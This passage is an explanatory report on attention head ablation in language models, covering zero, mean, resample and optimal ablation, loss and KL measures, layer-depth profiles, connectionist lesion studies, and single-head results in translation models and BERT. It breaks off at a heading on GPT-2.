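# Removing attention heads to measure how a language model's sensitivity to degraded inputs depends on layer depth

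## Attention heads, layers and two kinds of degraded input

Attention head ablation is a method for studying language models. Researchers switch off some of a model's attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that copy information from earlier positions in a text to the current one, and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. They do this without retraining the model. While it processes a text, they replace the chosen heads' output with something uninformative, such as zeros, and leave everything else in place. Repeating the measurement at each layer gives a layer profile, a curve showing how much worse predictions become when heads in each layer are switched off.

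The shape of that curve depends partly on the input the layers receive, which can be degraded in two ways. This report uses "degraded text" for text full of typing errors, which affects every layer, and "upstream damage" for a fault inside the model, which affects later layers because each layer computes from the output of earlier ones. The two conditions raise different questions about depth, and the difference is easiest to see by following a signal through the model.

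### From text to a prediction

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or part of a word. The most common design is the decoder-only transformer, in which each position in the text uses information only from itself and earlier positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the full computation.

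The model first converts each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers from a learned table. This embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the layers update at that token position. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The number of layers also varies. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged one-billion-parameter models, including Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, which have 16 layers each, and Gemma 3, which has 26. Because layer counts differ, researchers often compare models by relative depth. For example, layer 8 of 16 and layer 13 of 26 are both at 50% depth.

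Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block contains the heads and is the only place where information moves between positions. The feed-forward block works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies by another matrix. Both blocks add their output to the residual stream and do not overwrite it. For position $i$ and layer $l$, with $H$ heads,

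$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_i^{l,h} + f_i^{l}$$

where $x$ is the residual stream, $a^{l,h}$ the output of head $h$, and $f$ the output of the feed-forward block, which the model computes after the heads have added theirs. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, start from the same equation in their analysis of a 64-layer coding model.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix to produce one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials.

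### A layer's attention output is a sum over heads

A head's output at position $i$ is

$$a_i^{l,h} = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}^{l,h}\, x_j^{l-1} W_V^{l,h}\Big) W_O^{l,h}$$

and the weights $\alpha$ come from

$$\alpha_{i,j}^{l,h} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i^{l-1}W_Q^{l,h})\,(x_j^{l-1}W_K^{l,h})^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

The four $W$ matrices are learned, and each head has its own output matrix. The head forms a query at the current position and a key at each available position. The product of query and key gives a score, and the softmax converts the scores into weights that sum to one. The head takes a weighted average of the value vectors $x_jW_V$ and projects the result back to the width of the residual stream through $W_O$. The divisor $\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the width of the head (often 64 or 128), stops the scores from growing with that width. *Attention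 Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that without this divisor, the softmax would enter a region where gradients almost vanish and training stalls.

Suppose a head at the end of "The capital of France is" puts a weight of 0.9 on "France" and a total of 0.1 on the other positions. Its output then consists mostly of what $W_V$ and $W_O$ extract from the residual stream at "France". The attention weights determine how much each position contributes to the output, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information the head transfers.

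The original description of the transformer, from 2017, does not present a layer as a sum. It places the heads' results side by side in one long vector and multiplies that vector by a single large output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, show that the two descriptions are equivalent. If one cuts the large matrix into one block per head, multiplying the long vector by the whole matrix gives the same result as multiplying each head's part by its own block and adding up the products:

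$$[r^1, r^2, \dots, r^H]\begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 \\ W_O^2 \\ \vdots \\ W_O^H \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r^h W_O^h$$

The long vector is faster to compute, but the sum shows clearly that heads in the same layer do not depend on one another's outputs.

This is why an experimenter can remove one head while the rest still run. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiply each head's term by a mask variable $\xi_h$, so that the attention output becomes $\sum_h \xi_h a^{l,h}$. The model is intact when every $\xi_h$ is 1, and setting one of them to 0 removes that head's term. The sum keeps the same width, so the next block can still use it. Even if every head in a layer is masked, the residual stream continues upward without what that layer's attention would have added. The Llama model above has 32 heads in each of its 16 layers, so one head is about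 3% of its layer's heads and 0.2% of the model's 512.

Attention heads are independent of one another only within a layer. Ferrando and colleagues write the logits as a sum of contributions from each head, each feed-forward block and the original embedding. Removing a head has a direct effect, the loss of its own term in this sum, and an indirect effect, because every later component takes the residual stream as input and produces a different output when the stream changes. Toy models show the direct effect most clearly. In a one-layer transformer without feed-forward blocks, such as the one in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025), the final residual stream contains only the embeddings and the head outputs, and there is no later layer to produce an indirect effect.

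Normalisation, which the equations above and most published versions leave out, complicates the sum a little. Current models rescale the residual stream before each block by a factor that depends on the whole vector, so removing one head can change the size of every other contribution in the next block's input.

### Loss, perplexity and KL divergence

Once a head is gone, the experimenter has to say how much worse the model has become. The usual starting point is the loss on a token, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Its unit is the nat. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over the $N$ tokens of a text:

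$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} -\ln p(\text{correct token at } t)\Big)$$

A model that always hesitated among ten equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of 10, so lower is better.

KL divergence makes no use of the correct token. It compares the intact model's whole distribution $P$ with the ablated model's distribution $Q$ at the same position:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

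It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

The table shows how these measures behave with a vocabulary of four tokens. It compares two different ablations of the same intact model, and the first token is the correct one.

| | Intact | Ablation A | Ablation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 (correct) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Token 2 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Token 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
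| Token 4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Loss (nats) | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| Perplexity on this token | 1.43 | 2.50 | 1.43 |
| KL divergence from intact (nats) | 0 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

Ablation A lowers the probability of the correct token from 0.70 to 0.40. This raises the loss from 0.36 to 0.92 and multiplies perplexity on that token by 0.70/0.40 = 1.75. The KL divergence is the average rise in loss if the next token followed the intact model's distribution. It is smaller than the rise in loss on the correct token because it also includes the three other tokens, whose probabilities have doubled: 0.70 × ln 1.75 + 0.30 × ln 0.5 = 0.39 − 0.21 = 0.18.

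Ablation B leaves the correct token's probability at 0.70 and swaps the probabilities of tokens 2 and 4. The loss does not change, but the KL divergence is 0.11. Loss and perplexity measure how well the model predicts the text, while KL divergence measures how much the ablation changes the model's predictions, whether or not the original predictions were good. An ablation that raises the correct token's probability lowers the loss, but the KL divergence is still positive.

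Averaging over tokens can also hide severe damage to a few of them. If Ablation A affected only one token in a hundred-token text, the text's perplexity would rise by only about 0.6%. A head that matters a lot in rare situations may therefore look dispensable when judged by perplexity.

### Degraded text and upstream damage

Degraded text is input that was corrupted before the model processes it, such as text with typing errors, replaced tokens or shuffled word order, or disordered speech. The model's components are all intact, but the fault is present in the embeddings, so even the first layer receives corrupted input. The fault's position also matters because information in a decoder-only model flows only forwards. A wrong token in the middle of a sentence cannot affect the residual stream at the tokens before it.

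With upstream damage, the text is clean and the fault begins inside the model. Ablating heads in layer 5 leaves layers 1 to 4 unchanged, but the residual stream then lacks what those heads would have added, usually at every position, so layer 6 receives degraded input. Any ablation before the last layer damages the input to later layers in this way, whatever the experimenter meant to study. Degraded text is an extra condition that the experimenter has to introduce.

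To find the layers where a model depends on its attention heads to cope with corrupted text, one can perform the same ablation on clean and corrupted text and look for layers where it raises the loss more on the corrupted text. Corruption also raises the intact model's loss, so each increase is measured from the intact model's loss on the same text.

When upstream damage introduces a fault at a given depth, later layers may amplify it, pass it on unchanged or partly compensate for it (self-repair). The fault's depth limits all three effects. Information moves between positions only through attention, and Sen Sharma and colleagues point out that each move uses up a layer. A fault from layer 2 of a 16-layer model leaves 14 layers that can spread it to other positions or compensate for it, while a fault in the last layer's heads affects only the prediction at its own position.

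That makes a layer profile hard to interpret on its own. Heavy damage from early ablations could mean that early heads do essential work, or equally that their work is modest but the many layers after them handle the resulting fault badly. An ablation's position and the number of layers after it always change together, so only additional measurements can separate their effects.

Roll and colleagues note that in their own experiments, removing part of an input or part of a model can produce internal states unlike any that occurred in training, a further problem for both kinds of degraded input. They therefore treat the results as a controlled stress test and not as evidence of what a component normally does. A large effect may result from these unusual states as much as from the loss of a function.

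### From lesioned reading networks to transformer heads

Researchers were damaging artificial networks to learn about their organisation before the transformer existed. In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice published a model of deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage, in which a patient may read "river" aloud as "ocean". Plaut and Shallice (1993) give a full account in *Deep Dyslexia*. The network learned to map the spelling of 40 short words to their meanings. It had 28 input units for letters, 40 intermediate units and 68 units for features of meaning. Another 60 "clean-up" units pulled an approximate meaning towards the nearest correct one. Hinton and Shallice then removed units, cut connections or added random noise, at several levels of severity and ten times for each type of lesion.

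Nearly all the lesions produced visual errors ("cat" read as "cot"), semantic errors ("cat" as "dog") and mixtures of the two ("cat" as "rat") more often than chance. Visual errors were relatively more common when the damage was near the letters, and semantic errors when it was near the meanings. But lesions confined to the clean-up system at the semantic end still caused visual errors above chance, so the kind of error was weak evidence of where the damage lay.

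Another of their results shows the risk of drawing conclusions from one damaged network. Cutting the connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units spared the names of foods, with 75% correct against 34% for the next best category, but the same lesion did not have this effect in a second copy of the network trained from different random starting weights. The first result alone could have been taken as evidence of a specialised store of knowledge.

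*Attractor dynamics in word recognition* (2000), a later paper in this tradition, reports that a network of this type makes the same distinctive combination of semantic and visual errors when its input is degraded as when it is lesioned. People with no brain damage also made this combination of errors when they tried to recognise degraded words. An observer therefore could not tell from the errors alone whether the fault lay in the input or in the network.

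Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, compared several ways of damaging a network, including cutting connections, removing units and adding noise. In a model of routine action sequences, all of them except uniform scaling of the weights had equivalent effects. In a model of word meaning, the effects differed by method because of statistical regularities in the training data. Guest and colleagues also stress that a random lesion of a given size can fall in many different places, so researchers have to repeat it and average the results. The same applies to removing a random set of heads.

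Michel and colleagues applied the procedure to trained transformers in 2019, masking heads in a translation model and in BERT, an early language model that reads text in both directions. Masking a head blocks all of its output, just as removing a unit did in the older networks. But Hinton and Shallice built their network to imitate a particular human ability, whereas a transformer's heads acquire their roles during training.

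Roll and colleagues connect the two traditions by zeroing weights in the attention and feed-forward matrices of one layer at a time and scoring the resulting text for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Early lesions disproportionately produced semantic and syntactic symptoms, while lesions in the late-middle layers produced more phonological and fluency problems. In the 1991 network, semantic errors were instead associated with late damage. The networks' different outputs help explain this contrast, since the 1991 network produced meanings and a language model produces tokens.

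## How heads are switched off and how the damage is measured

Michel and colleagues removed whole heads, and Roll and colleagues zeroed individual weights. There are several other ways to damage attention in a trained transformer. These methods differ in what they remove and what they leave for later layers, so the choice of method can change how important a layer appears to be.

### Replacing a head's output

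Most experimenters intervene just before the output projection, after the head has computed $z_i^{l,h}$, its weighted average of value vectors. The head's output is then $a_i^{l,h} = z_i^{l,h} W_O^{l,h}$.

Zero ablation sets $z$ to zero. Multiplying zero by $W_O$ gives zero, so the head adds nothing to the residual stream, as if its mask variable $\xi_h$ were 0. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* on small GPT-2-style models with up to 12 layers. They zeroed one head at a time and subtracted the intact model's perplexity from the ablated model's.

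Zeroing a head's output removes both the part that varies with the text and the part that is the same for every text. The constant part can be large. Suppose every text begins with the same marker, and a head puts nearly all its attention weight on that marker whenever there is nothing to copy. No tokens precede the marker to influence it, so the residual stream at its position is identical in every text, and the head adds nearly the same vector each time.

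Mean ablation keeps the constant part. It replaces the output with its average over the texts and positions of a dataset $D$:

$$\tilde z_i^{l,h} = \mu^{l,h} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\, j}\big[z_j^{l,h}(x)\big]$$

Later layers still receive the head's typical contribution, but it no longer depends on the current text. The result depends on the choice of $D$. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) studied how models classify the sentiment of sentences in Indonesian and four related languages. They computed the averages from 75 Indonesian sentences, split equally between positive, neutral and negative so that the average would not favour one label. They used these averages when testing the other languages too. Experimenters who work with degraded text face the same choice, because averages from clean and corrupted text may differ.

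Resample ablation inserts the value that the head produced at the same position in another text $x'$, drawn at random from the dataset:

$$\tilde z_i^{l,h}(x) = z_i^{l,h}(x'), \qquad x' \sim D$$

The inserted vector is a real output of the head, but it carries information about the wrong text. If the head normally copies a name, the model loses the right name and receives a wrong one, and both changes can raise the loss. The result also depends on $x'$, so the experimenter has to average over many replacements.

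A short calculation shows how far each method moves a head's output. Let $\mu$ now stand for the average of the output $a$, and $\sigma^2$ for the average squared distance of the output from $\mu$. The average squared change is then

$$\text{zero: } \|\mu\|^2 + \sigma^2, \qquad \text{mean: } \sigma^2, \qquad \text{resample: } 2\sigma^2$$

For a head with $\|\mu\| = 3$ and $\sigma = 1$, these come to 10, 1 and 2. For a head with $\|\mu\| = 0.5$ and the same $\sigma$, they are 1.25, 1 and 2, so resampling makes the largest change. Zero ablation is therefore the harshest method only for heads with a large constant output.

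The mean makes the smallest change of any constant, but the smallest change does not guarantee the smallest loss. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, instead choose the constant that minimises the expected loss of the ablated model:

$$c^{*} = \arg\min_{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M_{z^{l,h} \leftarrow c}(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $M_{z^{l,h} \leftarrow c}$ is the model with the head's output fixed at $c$. Like mean ablation, this makes the head's output independent of the current text. Zero and the mean are both constants, so optimal ablation can never give a higher loss than either of them on the data used to choose $c^{*}$. No other constant could reduce the damage that remains. Li and Janson also used the method to search for circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task, and report smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier ablation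 methods gave. Optimal ablation takes more computation than mean ablation, because $c^{*}$ requires an optimisation for each head or set of heads, while one pass over the dataset gives the mean of every head.

### Changing attention weights or parameters

Replacing a head's output changes the residual stream, from which every later head computes its queries, keys and values. The fault can therefore change both where later heads attend and what they copy. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, describe a procedure that blocks the first of these effects, called pattern-preserving ablation. The model processes each text twice. In the first pass it is intact, and the experimenter records the attention weights of every head. In the second pass the experimenter ablates the chosen head and makes all the others use the recorded weights. A later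 head $h'$ in layer $l'$ then produces

$$\tilde a_i^{l',h'} = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}^{l',h'}\, \tilde x_j^{l'-1} W_V^{l',h'}\Big) W_O^{l',h'}$$

with $\alpha$ from the intact pass and $\tilde x$ from the damaged one. Upstream damage still affects the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks, but it cannot redirect attention. Comparing this result with that of ordinary zero ablation gives a rough idea of how much of the damage comes from redirected attention.

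Aoyama and Wilcox report similar results from the two procedures. They ablated single heads in models with 1 to 24 layers, but they measured how well a model's word probabilities predicted human reading times. Two procedures can give similar results on that measure and still raise the loss by different amounts.

Masking entries of the attention pattern is more selective. The experimenter stops a head from moving information from one position $k$ to another position $i$ and leaves its other transfers in place. The usual way is to set the score for that pair to minus infinity before the softmax. The weight $\alpha_{i,k}$ becomes zero and the remaining weights grow to fill the gap:

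$$\tilde\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\alpha_{i,j}}{1 - \alpha_{i,k}} \quad (j \ne k), \qquad \tilde\alpha_{i,k} = 0$$

In the earlier example, a head at the end of "The capital of France is" put a weight of 0.9 on "France" and a total of 0.1 on everything else. Masking "France" before the softmax multiplies the other weights by ten. The head stops copying from "France", but it adds ten times as much from the other words, which is a second disturbance. Setting the weight on "France" to zero after the softmax leaves the other weights unchanged, and the head's output usually shrinks. Setting every weight to zero after the softmax is the same as zero ablation of the whole head.

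Roll and colleagues worked on the parameters instead. They multiplied a weight matrix, entry by entry, by a random mask of zeros and ones:

$$\widetilde W = W \odot M, \qquad M_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(1-s)$$

The severity $s$ is the expected share of weights set to zero, and Roll and colleagues used 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The mask covers the matrix for the whole layer, so a severity of 25% damages every head a little rather than removing 25% of the heads. Roll and colleagues chose not to scale up the surviving weights to compensate, so on average the matrix's output is multiplied by $1-s$.

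The effect of zeroing weights depends on which matrix they belong to. Zeroing all of $W_V$ or $W_O$ reduces the output of the layer's heads to zero. Zeroing all of $W_K$ makes every score zero, so the softmax gives equal weight to all available positions and each head adds a plain average of its value vectors. Partial damage to $W_Q$ or $W_K$ has a milder version of the same effect. If a head scores two positions at 4 and 0, it gives them weights of 0.98 and 0.02. Halving the scores to 2 and 0 changes the weights to 0.88 and 0.12. Damaging $W_K$ therefore tests how much the model depends on selective attention, while zeroing a head's output tests how much it depends on the head at all.

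### When zero is an abnormal value

The main objection to zero ablation is that it may cause abnormal internal states, which is why Roll and colleagues call their lesions a stress test. They cite Peter Hase and colleagues, who raised the problem in 2021 for methods that explain a model's decision by deleting features of its input. A model trained on complete inputs may respond oddly to an incomplete one, so the change in its prediction reflects the strangeness of the input as well as the importance of the deleted feature. Similarly, later layers were trained with every head active and may respond oddly when an earlier head's output is set to zero.

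Suppose a head adds between 2.5 and 3.5 units along some direction of the residual stream, depending on the text, and no other component writes to that direction. A later feed-forward unit activates only when the value there is below 1, which never happens in the intact model. Zero ablation sets the value to 0, so the unit activates at every position. The loss may rise sharply even if the variation between 2.5 and 3.5 carried almost no useful information. Mean ablation would set the value to 3, and the unit would stay inactive.

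Experiments that set a head's output to zero are often repeated with mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average. If the result holds, it cannot be explained entirely by zero being an abnormal value. But an average can be abnormal too. A head that adds +3 after a plural subject and −3 after a singular one may have an average near 0, a value it never produces. Resampling the output from another input would insert +3 or −3, both normal values, but half the time the inserted value would contradict what the rest of the residual stream carries about the subject. Agreement between several methods is therefore better evidence than a result from any one of them.

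Roll and colleagues made such a check on one of their models, Gemma 3 1B, by replacing weights with averages instead of zeros. When they used the average of the whole matrix, the KL divergence from the intact model typically differed by only about 2% from its value under zeroing. This is a weak test because that average is close to zero, and the replacement values had only 0.2% of the norm of the weights they replaced. Averages of single rows or columns are further from zero, and the KL divergence typically differed from its value under zeroing by about 17% with row averages and 55% with column averages.

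The choice of replacement value also affected a comparison between damage to the key matrix and damage to the feed-forward matrices. Roll and colleagues expressed the difference between the two as a vector of differences in simple features of the generated text. They then used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, to compare the vector from zeroing with the vector from each other replacement. The similarity was 0.81 for the average of the whole matrix, but only 0.38 for row averages and 0.40 for column averages. Their zeroing results thus held up well when the replacement was close to zero, but less well when it was further away.

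Nur'aini and colleagues compared the two methods on head outputs, where the difference between zero and the mean can be larger. In Llama 3.2 1B they identified a circuit for sentiment classification that contained 63 of the model's 512 heads on average. They tested it in two ways, both based on the model's accuracy at choosing among the three sentiment labels. The knockout score is the percentage of the intact model's accuracy that is lost when the circuit's heads are ablated. The faithfulness score is the percentage that remains when every head outside the circuit is ablated:

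$$\text{Knockout}(C) = 100 \times \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{intact}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{ablate } C}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{intact}}}, \qquad \text{Faithfulness}(C) = 100 \times \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{keep } C}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{intact}}}$$

They ran the same tests on three other sets of equal size. One contained the least relevant heads, whose estimated contribution counted against the correct label. Another contained heads with an estimated contribution near zero. The third, a matched random control, contained heads drawn at random from outside the circuit. The table gives averages over Indonesian and the four other languages.

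| Set of heads (Llama 3.2 1B) | Knockout, mean ablation | Knockout, zero ablation | Faithfulness, mean ablation | Faithfulness, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 37.3 | 34.6 | 89.1 | 56.7 |
| Least relevant | 1.2 | 8.3 | 59.5 | 47.2 |
| Near zero | 3.4 | 3.8 | 61.1 | 43.9 |
| Random, outside the circuit | 13.9 | 19.3 | 62.0 | 54.6 |

Removing the circuit does the most damage under both methods, but the sizes of the effects depend on whether heads are zeroed or replaced with the mean. Zeroing the least relevant heads reduces accuracy by 8.3%, while replacing them with the mean reduces it by 1.2%. This would be expected if these heads contribute little information about sentiment but have a constant output that later layers depend on. The difference in damage between removing the circuit and removing the random set is 23 points under one method and 15 under the other.

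Faithfulness changes much more than knockout between mean and zero ablation. Under mean ablation, the circuit alone retains 89% of the accuracy and the random set 62%, but under zero ablation the gap shrinks to two points. The faithfulness test ablates about 88% of the model's heads, compared with about 12% in the knockout test, so any abnormality in the inserted values can build up far more. In the three-billion-parameter Llama model, the near-zero heads had a higher faithfulness score under zero ablation than the circuit, 69.9 against 64.0. Nur'aini and colleagues therefore treat knockout as the more informative score in this check. They had also used mean-ablation scores to choose which heads to prune from the circuit, which gives the circuit an advantage under mean ablation but not under zero ablation.

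A layer profile made with zero ablation can reflect both how much information each layer's heads supply and how large their constant output is. If the constant output varies with depth, the profile will vary with it. Repeating the profile with mean ablation shows whether its shape stays the same.

### A protocol for a layer profile

The following procedure measures a layer profile for random sets of heads.

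1. Fix the text. Every layer and every set of heads has to face the same tokens, because differences between texts can easily exceed the effect of removing a few heads. For mean or resample ablation, take the replacement values from separate text of the same kind.
2. Choose the ablated fraction, the share of heads to remove, and state whether it refers to the layer or the whole model. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, three heads are 25% of a layer but only 2% of the model.
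3. For each layer, draw several random sets of that size.
4. Ablate one set at a time and leave all other layers untouched.
5. At every token, record the loss and the KL divergence from the intact model. A full distribution can have more than 100,000 entries per token, so it is often easier to run the intact model alongside the ablated one than to store its predictions.
6. Average over tokens, and then over the sets for each layer.
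7. Plot the averages against relative depth, with error bars that show the variation between sets.

With $K$ sets $S_1, \dots, S_K$ in layer $l$ and $N$ tokens, the two quantities to plot are

$$\Delta_l = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\mathcal{L}(S_k) - \mathcal{L}(\varnothing)\big], \qquad D_l = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_t \,\|\, Q_t^{S_k}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}(S_k)$ is the average loss with set $S_k$ removed, $\mathcal{L}(\varnothing)$ is the intact model's loss, and $P_t$ and $Q_t^{S_k}$ are the intact and ablated models' distributions at token $t$.

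Several sets are necessary because heads in one layer can differ greatly in importance. Removing 25% of a 12-head layer means removing 3 heads, and there are

$$\binom{12}{3} = \frac{12 \times 11 \times 10}{3 \times 2 \times 1} = 220$$

ways to choose them. Suppose that removing one particular head raises the loss by 0.40 nats, that removing any of the others raises it by 0.02, and that these effects simply add up. The important head is in 55 of the 220 sets, and those sets raise the loss by 0.44. The other 165 raise it by 0.06. The true average is 0.155, but a single draw always gives 0.06 or 0.44, so it makes the layer look either nearly dispensable or almost three times as important as it is.

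Five draws would miss the important head 24% of the time. With 20 draws, the chance falls to 0.3%, and the standard error of the average is about 0.04 nats. A 12-layer model then needs 240 ablated runs. Testing all 220 sets in every layer would take 2,640 runs, which is feasible for a small model. But in a layer of 32 heads, removing 25% means choosing 8 heads from more than ten million possible sets, so sampling is the only option.

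Random masks on weights have the same problem. Roll and colleagues drew one mask per condition in their main experiment, then checked the variation separately with five masks at 75% severity in four layers of Gemma 3 1B. In simple features of the generated text, such as length and repetition, changing the mask on the same matrix made almost as much difference as lesioning a feed-forward matrix instead of the key matrix (2.42 against 2.51 in standardised units). The matrices were somewhat easier to tell apart in a smaller check that scored aphasia symptoms, where the distance between matrices was 1.27 times the distance between masks.

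Step 6 should average losses, not perplexities, because averaging perplexities gives extra weight to the sets with the highest losses. For example, losses of 3 and 5 correspond to perplexities of about 20 and 148, which average 84, while the average loss of 4 corresponds to a perplexity of about 55.

A difference in perplexity, the measure that Bali and colleagues used, also depends on the starting perplexity. A rise in loss of 0.1 nats takes a perplexity of 10 to about 11 and a perplexity of 100 to about 111, an increase ten times as large. Degraded text starts from a higher perplexity than clean text, so the same rise in loss would look like more damage on degraded text.

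The choice of text limits what a profile can show. Bali and colleagues measured perplexity on 100 chatbot-written prompts in many genres and formats, each roughly 15 to 80 tokens long. Such a set is easy to produce and covers varied material, but it reveals little about heads that copy information over hundreds of tokens.

Relative depth has two common definitions. Bali and colleagues divide a layer's number by the number of layers:

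$$r_l = \frac{l}{L}$$

Dividing the layer number by the number of layers, $l/L$, puts the fifth layer of eight at 62.5%. Roll and colleagues instead use $(l-1)/(L-1)$, which puts the first layer at 0%, the last at 100%, and the fifth of eight at 57%. The two definitions differ most at the first layer. The first definition puts it at 12.5% in an 8-layer model and about 8% in a 12-layer model, while the second puts it at 0% in both.

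### Equal fractions, unequal damage

The protocol removes the same share of heads from every layer, but this may not damage every layer equally. One complication is that heads in many recent models are not fully separate units, because several query heads share one set of keys and values. This design, called grouped-query attention, saves memory when the model generates text. All query heads in a group $g$ use the same two matrices, $W_K^{l,g}$ and $W_V^{l,g}$.

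Each query head has its own $W_Q$ and its own block of $W_O$, so an experimenter can still zero one head's output without affecting the others. Damage to the shared key and value matrices affects several heads at once. Llama 3.2 1B has 32 query heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so zeroing one set of values zeroes the output of four query heads, or 12.5% of the heads in the layer.

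Random sets of query heads also become less alike. Eight heads drawn from such a layer might include one from each of the eight groups, which leaves all the layer's keys and values in use, or they might make up two complete groups, which leaves two of the eight sets of keys and values with no effect. Both ablations remove 25% of the layer's query heads. An experimenter who removes two whole groups at a time can test all 28 possible pairs, but the profile then describes groups rather than single heads.

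Head outputs can also differ in size from layer to layer, and so can the residual stream they are added to. Suppose the three heads removed from a layer have a combined output of length 2. Zeroing them changes the residual stream by 20% of its length if the stream has length 10, but by 4% if it has length 50. The normalisation before each block divides by the size of the whole stream, so the next block's input changes about five times as much in the first case, although the same fraction of heads is ablated.

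Training choices also affect the size of head outputs. Bali and colleagues trained otherwise identical models with two standard optimisers, Adam and AdamW. AdamW steadily shrinks the weights during training, and the models trained with it had consistently smaller head outputs, though their perplexity on held-out text was nearly the same. Two models can therefore predict equally well but respond differently when the same fraction of heads is set to zero.

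One remedy is to measure the relative size of the change at the ablated layer and report it next to the damage:

$$\delta_l = \mathbb{E}_i\left[\frac{\big\|\sum_{h \in S}(\tilde a_i^{l,h} - a_i^{l,h})\big\|}{\|x_i^{l}\|}\right]$$

The formula adds the heads' changes before taking the length, because the heads' outputs can partly cancel. An experimenter can also vary the number of heads removed from each layer until $\delta_l$ is about the same in every layer.

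Roll and colleagues used similar matching to compare attention and feed-forward lesions, pairing each feed-forward lesion with the attention lesion in the same layer whose effect on the final layer's residual stream was closest in size. Across 96 pairs, the symptom profiles still differed by a median of 28.3 percentage points, so the size of this effect did not explain the difference between the two kinds of lesion.

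Disturbances have to be matched in size at the layer where the heads are removed. Matching them at the final layer would equalise how much of each disturbance reaches the end of the model, which is part of what the layer profile should measure. Size still explains only part of the effect, because later weight matrices can amplify a change in one direction and nearly cancel a change of equal length in another.

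## Removing heads one at a time or one layer at a time

The smallest head ablation removes a single head. Michel and colleagues did this in 2019 with two models. The first translates English into French, using an encoder to process the English sentence and a decoder to generate the French one. The encoder and decoder each have 6 layers, with 16 heads in each attention block. The second model is BERT, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The researchers had trained it further to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

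### Single heads in translation models and BERT

The intact model scored 36.05 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100. The encoder has 96 heads, which move information among the English words. Zeroing them one at a time changed the score significantly (p < 0.01) for only 8 heads, and for 4 of those the score rose. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 96 tests at that threshold. The largest loss, 0.53 BLEU, came from removing a head in the first layer. The next largest came from another head in the first layer, followed by one head each in the fifth and sixth, so the losses show no steady trend with depth.

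To check whether these results were specific to the test sentences, Michel and colleagues repeated the removals on text from a different domain. For both models, the effects of removing a head on the two test sets had a correlation above 0.5, and the heads with the largest effects tended to be the same.

A head can also look unnecessary because other heads in its layer do similar work. To test this, Michel and colleagues removed all but one head from a layer, which is 94% of the layer's heads in the translation model. They tried keeping each head in turn and recorded the best result. The table gives the change in BLEU for each of that model's three types of attention.

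| Type of attention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder self-attention | −1.31 | −0.16 | +0.12 | −0.15 | +0.02 | −0.36 |
| Encoder-decoder attention | +0.24 | +0.06 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −1.55 | −13.56 |
| Decoder self-attention | −0.03 | +0.12 | +0.18 | +0.17 | −0.04 | +0.24 |

Removing self-attention heads, which let positions in a text draw on other positions in the same text, has almost the same effect at every layer except the first encoder layer. For encoder-decoder attention, the effect rises steeply toward the last layer, where the score falls by 13.56 points even when the best single head is kept. The decoder receives information about the English sentence only through this attention. Decoder-only models have no equivalent block, so the steep rise does not apply to them.

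In BERT, no layer lost a significant amount of accuracy when reduced to one head. The largest loss was 0.96%, in layer 9.

Using the same data to choose which head to keep and to score the model inflates the results. When Michel and colleagues chose the head on separate data, all of BERT's layers still passed the test, but only half of the translation model's layers did.

### An exception in GPT-2

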